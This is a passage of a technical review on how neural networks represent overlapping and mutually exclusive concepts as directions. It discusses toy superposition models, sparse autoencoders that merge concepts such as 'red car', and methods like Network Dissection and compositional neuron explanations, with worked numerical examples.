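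Part of the result may follow from arithmetic alone. If a parent's vector were exactly the average of its children's vectors, the differences between the children and the parent would sum to zero, whatever the network had learned. Their average inner product with the parent would also be zero, and the differences for siblings would on average point away from each other. A mean cosine near zero is therefore stronger evidence if the cosines for individual pairs are also near zero. This objection does not apply to a second finding by Shang and colleagues. After a single rotation to align two vision models, the step from one concept to another in one model had an average cosine of 0.73 with the same step in the other, compared with almost zero for untrained networks.

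In an interpretable basis, therefore, "mammal" and "dog" cannot be perpendicular coordinates, but "mammal" and "what distinguishes dogs from other mammals" can. The second coordinate no longer matches an ordinary word, and it makes sense only in relation to the first. The labels "car" and "car door" can occur in the same combinations as "mammal" and "dog", so a similar split is conceivable for parts, but Shang and colleagues tested only kinds.

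## Experiments on synthetic data where the true concepts are known

With synthetic data, the experimenter decides which concepts exist and which can occur together, and can then compare the directions that a network or a method produces with the known answer. Photographs don't come with a list of the concepts a network uses, so nobody can use them to check directly whether a detector has the right direction.

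### More concepts than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of n numbers into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then restore it. Each number in the list stands for the strength of one concept and is usually zero, because most concepts are absent from most inputs. The network computes

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

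and training reduces the squared difference between x and x′. Superposition is the term for storing more concepts than there are dimensions. Column wᵢ of W is the writing direction of concept i, and the network also reads along wᵢ, because the same matrix appears in both steps. The restored strength of concept i is therefore

ReLU(|wᵢ|²xᵢ + sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ over all other concepts j + bᵢ).

The sum is interference from the other concepts. It would vanish if all directions were perpendicular, but there isn't room for that.

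Some of the experiments used sets of related concepts. In a co-occurring set, either all concepts are present or none, like the fur, ears and eyes of an animal, but each has its own random strength. In an exclusive set, at most one concept is present at a time. Networks with two dimensions arranged them as follows:

| Concepts | Directions after training |
|---|---|
| Two exclusive pairs | Opposite within each pair |
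| Two co-occurring pairs | Perpendicular within each pair |
| Three co-occurring pairs | A hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side |

Two exclusive concepts can share one dimension without loss if they have opposite directions. Suppose car has the direction +1 and plane has −1. A car of strength 0.8 gives the value h = 0.8 in that dimension, and the network correctly restores ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 for car and ReLU(−0.8) = 0 for plane. If a car of strength 0.8 and a plane of strength 0.5 could be present together, h would be 0.3, and the network would restore 0.3 for car and 0 for plane.

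The result for co-occurring concepts conflicts with the rule of Doumanoglou and colleagues, under which positively correlated concepts need directions less than 90 degrees apart. These concepts are always present together, yet their directions are perpendicular whenever there are enough dimensions. The network has to reconstruct two strengths that vary independently, and perpendicular directions keep them separate. Angles fall below 90 degrees only when the concepts are crowded. If they are crowded further, the two concepts merge. The network then stores (a + b)/√2 and drops (a − b)/√2, so no detector can tell the concepts apart. With three co-occurring pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when its concepts were present in less than about 5 percent of inputs, and all three merged from about 25 percent.

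Opposite directions don't prove that concepts exclude each other. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on 400 independent, equally common concepts in 30 dimensions, and these concepts formed opposite pairs over a wide range of frequencies. If two independent concepts are each present in 1 percent of inputs, they occur together in only one input in 10,000, so they rarely interfere with each other when they share a line. Exclusive concepts share a line only when dimensions are scarce.

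In a recent follow-up, *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that the arrangement of the directions depends on how scarce dimensions are. They trained the same kind of network on 12 concepts whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the directions lay around a circle, with correlated concepts close together. With six to ten dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were perpendicular. The relations between the concepts were the same throughout, so someone judging them by the angles alone would have reached a different conclusion in each case.

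Prieto and colleagues then replaced the artificial concepts with 10,000 words from Wikipedia, where each input records which words occur in a stretch of 20 lines. The network put correlated words close together, and the interference between them often helped. For example, "December" raises the restored score of "Christmas", which is usually correct because the two words tend to occur together. This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Keeping d concepts apart with directions of length 1 requires a total squared weight of about d, whereas a projection onto m shared dimensions requires only m. Clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but adding weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, made them stronger again. A detector that responds to a correlated concept may therefore reflect an efficient way of storing the data rather than a training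 failure.

### Colours and shapes in computer-generated pictures

In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a large trained model, using pictures whose concepts they knew. The pictures came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes, and each showed a single sphere, cube or cylinder in red, green or blue. The colours are mutually exclusive, as are the shapes, and all nine combinations of colour and shape occur. They used the average embedding of all pictures showing a concept as its true direction. After they subtracted the overall average, the colour directions were roughly perpendicular to the shape directions, but the directions within each group were not perpendicular to each other.

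Part of this pattern follows from arithmetic. If all combinations are equally common, the three centred colour averages sum to zero, so they cannot all be perpendicular. The right angles between groups are also weaker evidence than they seem. Stein and colleagues prove that such angles are to be expected, but their proof assumes that the nine combinations have random, unrelated embeddings. The averages for colours and shapes are then nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, even though the model has not separated colour from shape. (Right angles aren't automatic, since the untrained network that Uselis and colleagues measured lacked them.) Their test of whether embeddings are sums of parts is stricter, because the best sums of a colour part and a shape part would account for only half of the variance in nine random embeddings.

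Stein and colleagues call concept vectors compositional if a positive weighted sum of "red" and "sphere" gives "red sphere". Detectors can separate their examples perfectly and still fail this condition. The paper illustrates this with red and blue cubes and spheres, and a version with numbers is easy to construct:

| | Red sphere (1, 1) | Red cube (−1, 1) | Blue sphere (1, −1) | Blue cube (−1, −1) |
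|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red score along (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Blue score along (1, −2) | −1 | −3 | 3 | 1 |

With thresholds of zero, both detectors are always right. But the red and blue directions add up to (2, 0), the direction of spheres, and 0.75 × red + 0.25 × blue is (1, 1), the embedding of a red sphere. An analyst who broke this embedding into concept vectors could report that a red sphere is partly blue. In the terms of the previous section, (1, 2) is a good reading direction for red but a bad writing direction. The directions (0, 1) for red and (0, −1) for blue avoid the problem because their weighted sums stay on the vertical axis.

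To find vectors that do combine, Stein and colleagues developed Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), which searches for a whole exclusive group at a time and needs no labels:

1. Start with a random subspace of a few dimensions.
2. Project all embeddings onto the subspace and sort them into K clusters by direction. The centre of each cluster is a candidate concept.
3. Keep the clusters fixed and adjust the subspace so that they become tighter and further apart. An extra term keeps the centres in line with the cluster averages in the full space.
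4. Alternate between steps 2 and 3 until the result is stable, then save the K centres.
5. Subtract from every embedding the part that lies in the subspace, and begin again with what remains.

Step 5 replaces Z, whose rows are the embeddings, with Z − ZPPᵀ, where the columns of P span the subspace. Every later group is then perpendicular to the earlier ones, while concepts within a group can be at any angle. Each round assigns every picture to exactly one cluster, so a picture gets one concept per group and several in total. Ordinary clustering in the full space would give each picture a single concept. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, would force even red and blue to be perpendicular. The drawback of CCE is that the analyst has to choose the number of groups and the number of concepts in each.

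For the main comparison, Stein and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each combination from the scores of its component concepts. They report mean average precision, which is 1 if every picture that shows a combination ranks above every picture that doesn't. They also measured the cosine between each method's directions and the true ones. The bird pictures are photographs, with three colours and three sizes.

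| Method | Combinations, CLEVR | Combinations, birds | Cosine with truth, CLEVR | Cosine with truth, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 1.000 | 0.808 | 1 | 1 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.992 | 0.770 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.503 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.745 | 0.661 |
| K-means clustering | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.728 | 0.719 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.732 | 0.696 |
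| Random directions | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.059 | 0.043 |

On CLEVR, CCE recovers the true concepts almost exactly. But PCA predicts combinations nearly as well with directions far from the true ones, so a high score on this test doesn't mean that each direction matches the concept it is named after. Semi-NMF, which builds embeddings from non-negative amounts of each concept, has the opposite problem. It separates pictures with a concept from those without it fairly well (an average ROC-AUC of 0.907, where 1 is perfect), but ranks last among the methods in the table, apart from random directions.

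On the birds, PCA beats CCE at predicting combinations, even though CCE's directions are closer to the true ones. Adding concept scores can rank objects wrongly even when each detector is accurate. Suppose a red sphere scores 0.6 for red and 0.6 for sphere, while a red cube scores 0.95 and 0.3. Two detectors with thresholds of 0.5 classify both objects correctly, but the cube ranks higher as a "red sphere" because its total is 1.25 and the sphere's is 1.2. This is a counterexample to a theorem in the paper's appendix that perpendicular vectors compose whenever each one ranks its own concept perfectly. Yes/no answers for overlapping concepts are easier to combine than vectors, because a patch is a red sphere whenever both detectors return yes.

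### Why "red car" can cost less than "red" and "car"

CCE needs to know how many groups there are. A sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Fel and colleagues built their dictionary for DINOv2, doesn't. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding h as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ that is zero or positive. There are usually more directions than dimensions, but only a few are active for any one input. A common training loss is

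|h − ĥ|² / |h|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The second term is the L1 penalty, which keeps most strengths at zero. All directions have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by using long directions with small strengths.

Suppose that car and red have perpendicular writing directions e₁ and e₂ of length 1, and that a red car has the embedding e₁ + e₂. An autoencoder with one unit for each concept reconstructs this embedding perfectly with strengths of 1 and 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single "red car" unit with the direction (e₁ + e₂)/√2 also reconstructs it perfectly, with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. With k perpendicular concepts, combining them reduces the penalty from k to √k times λ. Combining never increases the penalty for an input that contains all the concepts in these proportions, because the length of a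 sum of vectors cannot exceed the sum of their lengths.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether this happens in training. They used two groups of two mutually exclusive concepts, like car or plane and red or white. Every input had one concept from each group, and all four pairs were equally common. A toy network like the one Elhage and colleagues used compressed these inputs to two dimensions. The network put the two concepts in each group in opposite directions and the two groups at right angles. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the compressed inputs.

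In the first experiment, both concepts in an input had the same strength. Of five autoencoders with the main settings, only one found any of the original concepts, and most of the other directions represented pairs such as "red car". In the comments on the post, a reader named Lawrence derived the comparison of 2 with √2 and argued that the test was unfair, and Anders agreed. With equal strengths, every embedding lies on one of the two diagonals between the groups, so the pairs are the natural concepts of this data.

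The second experiment is harder to dismiss, because the strengths were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly, and the penalty explains why. For a car of strength a and red of strength b, the penalty for separate units is a + b, which averages 1. Pair units can reproduce the same embedding by mixing "red car" with a neighbour such as "white car", for a penalty of √2 times the larger of a and b. That averages √2 × 2/3, or 0.94, which is 6 percent lower. Lawrence instead attributed the result to the diagonals being the main directions of variation, but the embeddings fill a square evenly and vary equally in all directions.

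In a third experiment, Anders and colleagues let some inputs contain only one concept. The same calculation gives these average penalties, in multiples of λ, if the toy network still arranges the concepts in the same way:

| Inputs with a single concept | Separate units | Pair units |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Separate units incur a lower L1 penalty than units for pairs of concepts once about 22 percent of inputs contain only one concept. But some autoencoders still learned units for pairs when 75 percent of inputs did. The L1 penalty cannot explain this, so training probably got stuck in a poor solution. Demian Till, whose earlier post raised the concern about combined concepts, suspected the same problem in the first experiment.

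Anders and colleagues also added a penalty on the cosines between directions, which didn't help. The four pair directions are the four original directions rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles among them are the same. Any method that only requires certain angles needs another criterion to choose between a correct basis and a rotated one.

Two groups of two are also unusually favourable to pairs, since there are as many pairs as concepts, four of each. With 100 kinds of object and 11 colours, there are 111 concepts but 1,100 pairs, most of them rare. Anders and colleagues expect that autoencoders would then recover the original concepts, except where two of them nearly always occur together. Fire engine and red, for example, would probably merge into one unit.

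### Autoencoders with built-in structure

One response is to build the groups into the autoencoder. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives each general concept its own small autoencoder, which works in a low-dimensional subspace and runs only when the general concept is active. Each small autoencoder keeps only its strongest unit, so "dog" can be active with "corgi" or "greyhound" but not both, which makes the breeds an exclusive group. Several general concepts can be active at once, so the full autoencoder can represent one specific concept from each of several groups, as in the table of car and plane patches at the start.

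On embeddings from the language model Gemma 2-2B, this design reconstructed the data better than a standard autoencoder and produced sensible families, such as "divorce" and "engagement" under a concept for marriage. But better reconstruction doesn't establish that the groups are correct, and Muchane and colleagues note that they have no clear way to measure whether the concepts combine properly. Colours also don't fit well in a tree, because each specific concept belongs to only one general concept. "Red" would need one copy under "car" and another under "plane" unless training produced a separate family for colours.

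*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) selects an autoencoder's units with matching pursuit, an older algorithm. The algorithm finds the direction with the largest inner product with the embedding, subtracts the embedding's component along that direction, and repeats the search on the remainder, which is perpendicular to the direction just used. This suits a tree in which general and specific concepts are perpendicular but concepts at the same level may have similar directions. On a synthetic tree of this kind, matching pursuit was the only method tested that preserved both the similarities within levels and the separation between levels.

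Matching pursuit has no L1 penalty, but it still favors a "red car" unit. For a red car at (1, 1), the car and red directions each have an inner product of 1 with the embedding, while the combined direction has an inner product of √2. If the dictionary contains all three, the algorithm picks "red car" first and leaves a residual of zero. The synthetic tree tests whether the method handles general and specific concepts, which is a different problem from separating overlapping ones.

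### When is a concept basic?

The dispute over the first Anders experiment was about whether the true concept was "red car" or "red". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a mathematical criterion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They compare a set of concepts to a vocabulary and count both the words in the vocabulary and the words needed to describe an input. Someone who always sees a tree next to a sidewalk could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But a tree on its own would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Combined concepts stop saving words when their parts also occur separately, as in the calculation with single-concept inputs above.

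Their first theorem assumes that every embedding is a sum of at most K basic concepts, and that every set of K concepts occurs together in a sufficient variety of strengths. Under these assumptions, any smaller vocabulary that still describes every input exactly needs at least 2K words for some inputs. Exclusive groups violate the second assumption because no patch is both car and plane, so the theorem doesn't determine the basic concepts for data like that of Anders and colleagues. The theory also requires that different combinations of a few concepts have clearly different embeddings, which rules out the opposite directions that toy networks use for exclusive pairs.

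A second theorem, more useful here, guarantees that autoencoders too small to hold every concept recover those that are common enough compared with the ones left out. It requires, among other things, that each concept sometimes occurs without each of the others. Exclusive concepts satisfy this easily, but concepts that always occur together are impossible to separate. A version for families covers a general concept with two exclusive specific ones. It guarantees that the autoencoder finds when each concept is active, but not its exact direction or the angles between directions, because one can shift part of the general concept's direction into the specific ones without changing which inputs activate them.

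Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two text embedding models, using autoencoders that limit the number of active units instead of applying an L1 penalty. About 70 percent of the directions in an autoencoder with 4,096 units had a close match in every larger one, up to 131,072 units. A unit for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the autoencoder grew, because units for longer beginnings such as "ab" responded to some of those words instead. Its accuracy rose again at the largest sizes. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller autoencoders more active units, so a limit that is too tight encourages combined units, much as the L1 penalty does.

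Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, question whether a concept should correspond to one unit. They define a concept as the set of its examples. A single linear detector can isolate a concept only if one flat boundary separates these examples from all others, which is impossible when they form a cluster surrounded by other clusters. Several detectors can isolate such a cluster if each excludes some of its neighbours and an example is counted as the concept only when all the detectors are positive. In a synthetic test with a surrounded cluster, the best single unit had an F1 score of 0.405 (1 means no missed or false detections), and seven units together reached 0.887. On photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the score rose from 0.446 with one unit to 0.768 with five.

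Single units can do better in autoencoders that keep only the most active units, where competition sharpens each unit's response. Twelve of the 15 photograph and text classes reached their best score with one such unit. But when a concept needs several units, none of them matches it alone, and giving each a single name would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues also found apparent hierarchies among overlapping synthetic clusters whose labels had no hierarchy. The regions for inner clusters covered 92 to 95 percent of their outer neighbours, while the regions for outer clusters covered 70 to 73 percent of their inner neighbours. A tree of concepts in a trained network may therefore come from the positions of the clusters rather than their meanings.

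### From synthetic data to photographs

Stein and colleagues got worse results on the birds than on CLEVR, which gives some idea of how much synthetic data leaves out. Even the true concept averages predicted combinations less well on the birds. A poor search can't explain this, because the averages come directly from the labels. Either colour and size don't combine by simple addition in CLIP's embeddings of birds, or the labels don't match what the photographs show.

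Experimenters also choose how often concepts occur together in synthetic data. Red spheres were as common as blue ones in these experiments, but red fire engines far outnumber blue ones in photographs. Such frequencies determined whether concepts merged in the toy networks and whether pair units gave a lower loss in the autoencoders, so results for balanced data may not carry over to photographs. Some synthetic datasets, such as Nicolson and colleagues' Elements, deliberately vary the balance, but the experimenter still has to guess which correlations matter in real pictures.

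Photographs also lack a complete list of concepts to compare with. On the full bird collection, CCE found a direction for birds held in people's hands, a concept missing from the labels. The pictures that score highest on this direction confirm that it responds to such birds, but nobody can say whether this is one of the model's own concepts or a mixture of "hand" and "bird". The number of exclusive groups is also unknown.

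Finally, the CLEVR test used one embedding for each whole single-object picture, which avoids the mixed content of patches at the edge of a car. The toy networks also had to reconstruct every concept in their input, but an image classifier doesn't. If neural collapse has removed the colour of cars from the classifier's embeddings, no method can find a direction for it, even one that works well on data where the colour is certain to be present.

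## Training and naming detectors with annotated photographs

People annotate photographs by labeling what they see in each part of the picture. Some researchers train new detectors on these annotations, while others look for the annotation that best fits each existing unit in a network. In both approaches, the choice of which concepts to treat as exclusive and which to let overlap can affect the results as much as the network does.

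### The choice of negatives

A linear classifier learns from examples with the concept (positives) and without it (negatives). For Interpretable Basis Decomposition, Zhou and colleagues drew negatives from patches whose annotations lack the concept, so the negatives for "car" can show a wall, a person, the sky or a plane. They used 20 negatives for each positive and five rounds of hard negative mining, which finds negatives that the current classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong. For "car" these are probably trucks and buses, so training concentrates on the exclusive concepts that most resemble cars.

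Red patches appear in both the positive and negative examples for "car", so redness helps the car detector only if cars are red more or less often than other things. If most red patches in the photographs were on cars, the detector would respond partly to red, which would make it more accurate on similar photographs.

The trained detectors ranked patches fairly well, with a mean average precision from 0.625 for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to 0.804 for ResNet-50. But this score doesn't use thresholds, so it doesn't measure how often the detectors for two exclusive objects both return yes for the same patch.

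Kim and colleagues normally use random pictures as negatives, but they also propose relative CAVs, which they train on related concepts. To get a relative CAV for "striped", the analyst uses dotted and meshed pictures as the negatives. This choice has a large effect on the angles between directions. Take a simple classifier whose direction runs from the average embedding of the negatives to that of the positives. Suppose that the averages for brown hair, black hair and random pictures are all equally far apart, so that they form an equilateral triangle:

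- With random pictures as negatives, the two hair directions run along two sides of the triangle from the same corner, 60 degrees apart.
- If each hair colour provides the negatives for the other, the directions are opposite, 180 degrees apart.

The embeddings are the same in both cases. If the two hair colours are closer to each other than to random pictures, the angle in the first case is below 60 degrees. This may be why Kim and colleagues found that such CAVs were far from perpendicular. With three textures and the same number of pictures of each, the three relative directions add up to zero. If they also have equal lengths, they are exactly 120 degrees apart, whatever the network has learned about textures.

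Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, provide measurements that fit this explanation. They learned a weight for every filter (the same thing as a unit) in a layer of AlexNet, once to mark the pixels that show a concept and once to decide whether an image contains it. For the pixel task they trained only on images with the concept, so the negatives for "dog" were the other pixels in photographs of dogs. For the image task, half of the training examples were images without a dog, which could include images of cats. These are the five concepts closest to "dog" in each case, with the cosines between their weight vectors:

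| Pixel task | Image task |
|---|---|
| cat, 0.81 | muzzle, 0.73 |
| horse, 0.73 | paw, 0.65 |
| muzzle, 0.73 | tail, 0.52 |
| ear, 0.72 | nose, 0.47 |
| tail, 0.72 | torso, 0.44 |

The dog and cat directions have a cosine of 0.81, so they are only 36 degrees apart, although the concepts are exclusive. In the image task, cat is no longer among the five concepts nearest to dog, so its cosine with dog is at most 0.44. Fong and Vedaldi observe that the pixel task brings similar objects together, while the image task brings together things that belong to the same object. The change in negatives probably explains why cat is farther from dog in the image task. Parts may be close to the whole in this task because they appear in the same images, as a muzzle and a dog do, and the task ignores their positions.

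Fong and Vedaldi also score the pixel task only on images that contain the concept. A dog detector that responds to every cat therefore loses points for this only in photographs that contain both a cat and a dog. The training and scoring give little reason to expect that only one of the dog and cat detectors will respond to a given animal. A later section discusses the choice of negatives in a study of skin lesions.

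### Thresholds and forced choices

Separately trained detectors have separate thresholds, so a patch can get two yeses from an exclusive group or none at all. The alternative is to compare the scores within the group and pick the highest. The two rules give different answers for patches like these, where the scores are invented and all thresholds are zero:

| Patch | car | plane | sky | Separate thresholds | Highest score |
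|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roofline of a car against the sky | 2.0 | −4.0 | 1.8 | car and sky | car |
| grey road | −4.0 | −6.0 | −5.0 | none | car |

Separate thresholds give a sensible result in both rows, since the roofline patch shows car and sky and the road patch shows neither. The forced choice labels the road a car. An ordinary softmax gives "car" a probability of 0.67 there, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Adding a "none of the above" option, as in the formula of Deng and colleagues, lowers that probability to 0.02, but it still selects only car for the roofline patch. Separate thresholds may, however, accept both "car" and "bus" for a truck that resembles both, whereas a forced choice would limit the error to one label.

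Training with a softmax also pushes the directions apart. For each training example, the softmax probabilities and the correct labels each sum to 1, so the updates to the group's weight vectors sum to zero. If all the weights start at zero, the weight vectors always sum to zero, like the directions of a simplex. As with relative CAVs, their wide angles come from the training procedure. Detectors trained separately don't have this constraint, so the angles between them are more informative.

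### The angles between 660 detectors

Doumanoglou and colleagues measured such angles. They used the method of Zhou and colleagues to train detectors for 660 objects and parts in the last convolutional layers of ResNet-18 and VGG16, which both have 512 dimensions. They then computed the angle between every pair of directions. The last row of this table gives approximate values for 660 random directions:

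| | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 85.67° | 3.77° | 45.5° | 99.5° |
| VGG16 | 88.23° | 2.84° | 57.71° | 100.0° |
| Random directions | 90° | 2.5° | 79° | 101° |

Doumanoglou and colleagues conclude that the detectors are approximately perpendicular, which they see as support for perpendicular bases. However, a mean angle near 90 degrees is weak evidence that the network has learned to keep concepts apart, because random directions would be even closer to perpendicular. In D dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√D. For 512 dimensions this is 0.044, or about 2.5 degrees.

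The mean angle of 85.67 degrees is not due to chance, because with 217,470 pairs the mean for random directions would almost always be within 0.02 degrees of 90. It suggests that the 660 directions share a small component, with a length of about 0.27 if each direction has length 1. The negatives may be responsible, since all 660 classifiers drew them from the same collection of photographs. This would be a weaker form of the effect that produces the 60-degree angle in the triangle. Zhou and colleagues subtract the average of all the vectors from each one before using them. This removes the shared component and would bring the mean angle to roughly 90 degrees in any network.

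The smallest angles are also far smaller than chance would produce, so some pairs of detectors have related directions. These may be parts and wholes, or similar objects such as cats and dogs. The largest angles are no larger than chance would produce. Most of the pairs are exclusive, like car and sofa, so if exclusivity made directions point strongly apart, some angles should be well above 101 degrees. None are, which fits the earlier calculation that rare exclusive concepts have only a slight negative correlation.

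The 660 concepts do not include colours or materials, so the measurements cannot show whether the directions for car and red are closer to perpendicular than those for car and plane. That comparison is needed to test the theory of Doumanoglou and colleagues.

The concepts also leave out much of what the network uses. Zhou and colleagues explain a class by writing its weight vector in the final layer as a remainder plus a sum of concept vectors with positive coefficients. They add one concept at a time, choosing the one that shrinks the remainder most. In one example, the decision "living room" consists of 24.8 percent wall, 9.3 percent sofa, 6.25 percent table, several smaller contributions and a remainder of 40.2 percent. For ResNet-50 the remainder averages 65.9 percent. Some of it may be colour, texture or material, but Zhou and colleagues point out that some may not correspond to any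 human concept.

### One name for each unit

Network Dissection, the method of Bau and colleagues, needs no training. It treats every unit as a detector and looks for its name in Broden:

1. Set the unit's threshold so that the unit exceeds it at 0.5 percent of positions.
2. Enlarge the unit's grid to the size of the annotations, interpolating between cells, and mark everything above the threshold.
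3. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked area with every annotated concept.
4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a set of photographs has 1,000 car pixels and 800 red pixels, of which 200 are both. A unit that fires on exactly these 200 pixels is a perfect detector of red cars. Its IoU is 200/1,000 = 0.20 for car and 200/800 = 0.25 for red, so it gets the name "red". A unit that fires on all 1,600 pixels that are a car, red or both is named "car":

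| Unit fires on | IoU with car | IoU with red | IoU with the best combination | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red cars only | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.00 (car AND red) | red |
| all cars and everything red | 0.625 | 0.50 | 1.00 (car OR red) | car |

If a unit fires exactly where two concepts overlap, the rule always names it after the rarer one. If there were 1,200 red pixels instead of 800, the red-car unit would be called "car", although the unit itself would be the same. In Broden, a colour appears in 59,250 images on average and an object in 491, so a unit for red cars would probably be called "car".

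The fixed firing rate also biases naming against common colours. A unit marks about 0.5 percent of all pixels, so even if all of these are black, its IoU with "black" cannot exceed 0.005 divided by the fraction of pixels that are black. If a colour covers more than an eighth of the pixels, its IoU with any unit is below 0.04, so no unit can be named after it. The eleven colours cover 9 percent of pixels on average, and a colour with that coverage can reach an IoU of at most 0.055. The colour detectors that Bau and colleagues show from the early layers are for red, orange and yellow, which are probably among the less common colours.

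Real units show the same loss of information as the imaginary red-car unit. In GoogLeNet, another convolutional classifier, Bau and colleagues describe a unit named "airplane" that responds to jets and to white ellipsoids, and one named "dog" that responds to dogs and horses. In a test with human raters, 71 percent of the names for units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer described most of the highlighted patches, compared with 91 percent of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. The test covered only units that people could describe consistently, and an incomplete name can pass it, as "car" would for a unit whose fifteen patches all show red cars.

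There is good evidence that units are worth naming because they match human concepts better than arbitrary directions do. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the number of different concepts among the units' names fell by 80 percent, even though the rotation preserved the layer's information.

Fong and Vedaldi found, however, that a weighted combination of filters usually marks a concept's pixels at least as well as the best single filter. This was true for 92 percent of concepts in the first layer and 76 percent in the last. Most exceptions were concepts with few examples or very small objects, for which training worked poorly. They also found that some filters respond to several concepts. One filter in the last layer responds to the torsos of sheep, cows and horses, and about 15 percent of first-layer filters were the best filter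 for at least 20 different concepts.

### Names made of several concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, address the problem of single names by describing units with logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they use a beam search. They start with the ten best single concepts for a unit, extend each with every other concept using AND, OR and NOT, keep the ten best results, and repeat. In the example above, this search would find "car AND red" in its second round.

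They applied it to the 512 units in the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68 percent. For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

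Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the units and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 40 responded to at least some unrelated things. Seventy-eight of the 88 meaningful units detected something more general than any one label, such as towers, bathrooms or vertical rails. The other ten had the form "A AND NOT B", which narrows a concept. Most of the meaningful units therefore combine mutually exclusive alternatives, as in "sink OR toilet OR bathtub". Overlapping concepts like car and red seem to matter less for this network's units, at least among their strongest responses.

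The obvious objection is that longer formulas fit better by construction. A single concept also counts as a formula, so allowing more concepts cannot lower the best possible IoU, and a rise alone proves little. How easily does the IoU rise? Let I be the number of pixels that a formula shares with the unit, and U the number that either covers. Adding a concept with OR contributes i further shared pixels and e pixels where the unit doesn't fire, so the new IoU is

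(I + i) / (U + e).

This raises the IoU whenever i/e is greater than I/U. At an IoU of 0.059, the unit has to fire on only about 5.6 percent of the pixels that the new concept adds. An unrelated concept would usually still fail, because the unit fires on only 0.5 percent of all pixels. The concepts most likely to pass by chance are those with few images and those that merely appear in the same scenes as the unit's real target.

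Scoring the formulas on images that weren't used to choose them would show how much of the gain is real. Doumanoglou and colleagues, following Fong and Vedaldi, do this for single names, choosing each name on one set of images and scoring it on another.

Mu and Andreas have some evidence that does not depend on the IoU. A unit that responds to water that isn't blue contributes to the prediction "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", as expected from the formula. But the same edit fooled other networks, which don't contain this unit, so the result may reveal more about the photographs that all of them were trained on than about the unit. Another edit, placing an igloo in a corridor, changed the prediction to "clean room" in the original network but not in the others.

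They also report that longer formulas distinguish units better. When each unit is named with one concept, 15 units are called "pool table", and only 42 percent of the names belong to just one unit. When formulas can contain up to three concepts, 97 percent of them belong to just one unit. But there are 1,105 concepts and about 12 billion ways to write a formula with three of them, so even small differences between two similar units can lead to different formulas.

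### Better searches and other sources of labels

Mu and Andreas look only at the highest 0.5 percent of a unit's activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each. This matters for overlapping concepts because a unit might respond strongly to red cars and moderately to all other cars, and a formula for the top range alone would describe it as a detector of red cars.

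Beam search can also miss the best formula. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 200 pixels that show red cars, and the photographs contain 10,000 car pixels and 80,000 red pixels. The IoU is 0.02 for car and 0.0025 for red. If ten other concepts score above 0.02, the search drops both and never tests "car AND red", which has an IoU of 1. Testing every formula under the settings of Mu and Andreas would take about 280 trillion operations.

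In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) presented an algorithm that finds the exact optimum in about the same time as a beam search. It counts pixels with one label separately from pixels with several. For exclusive concepts, the scores of combinations follow from addition. The pixels that "car OR plane" shares with a unit are those of car plus those of plane, "car AND plane" covers nothing, and "car AND NOT plane" is the same as "car". For overlapping concepts, the counts only set limits. If car and red each cover 150 of a unit's 200 firing pixels, they overlap on between 100 and 150 of them. The algorithm uses such limits to discard formulas that cannot be the best before computing their exact scores.

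When the search involved overlapping concepts, 10 to 40 percent of the formulas from earlier beam searches were not optimal. So units are hard to name largely because concepts overlap, and published lists of formulas may contain too few combinations of common concepts like car and red.

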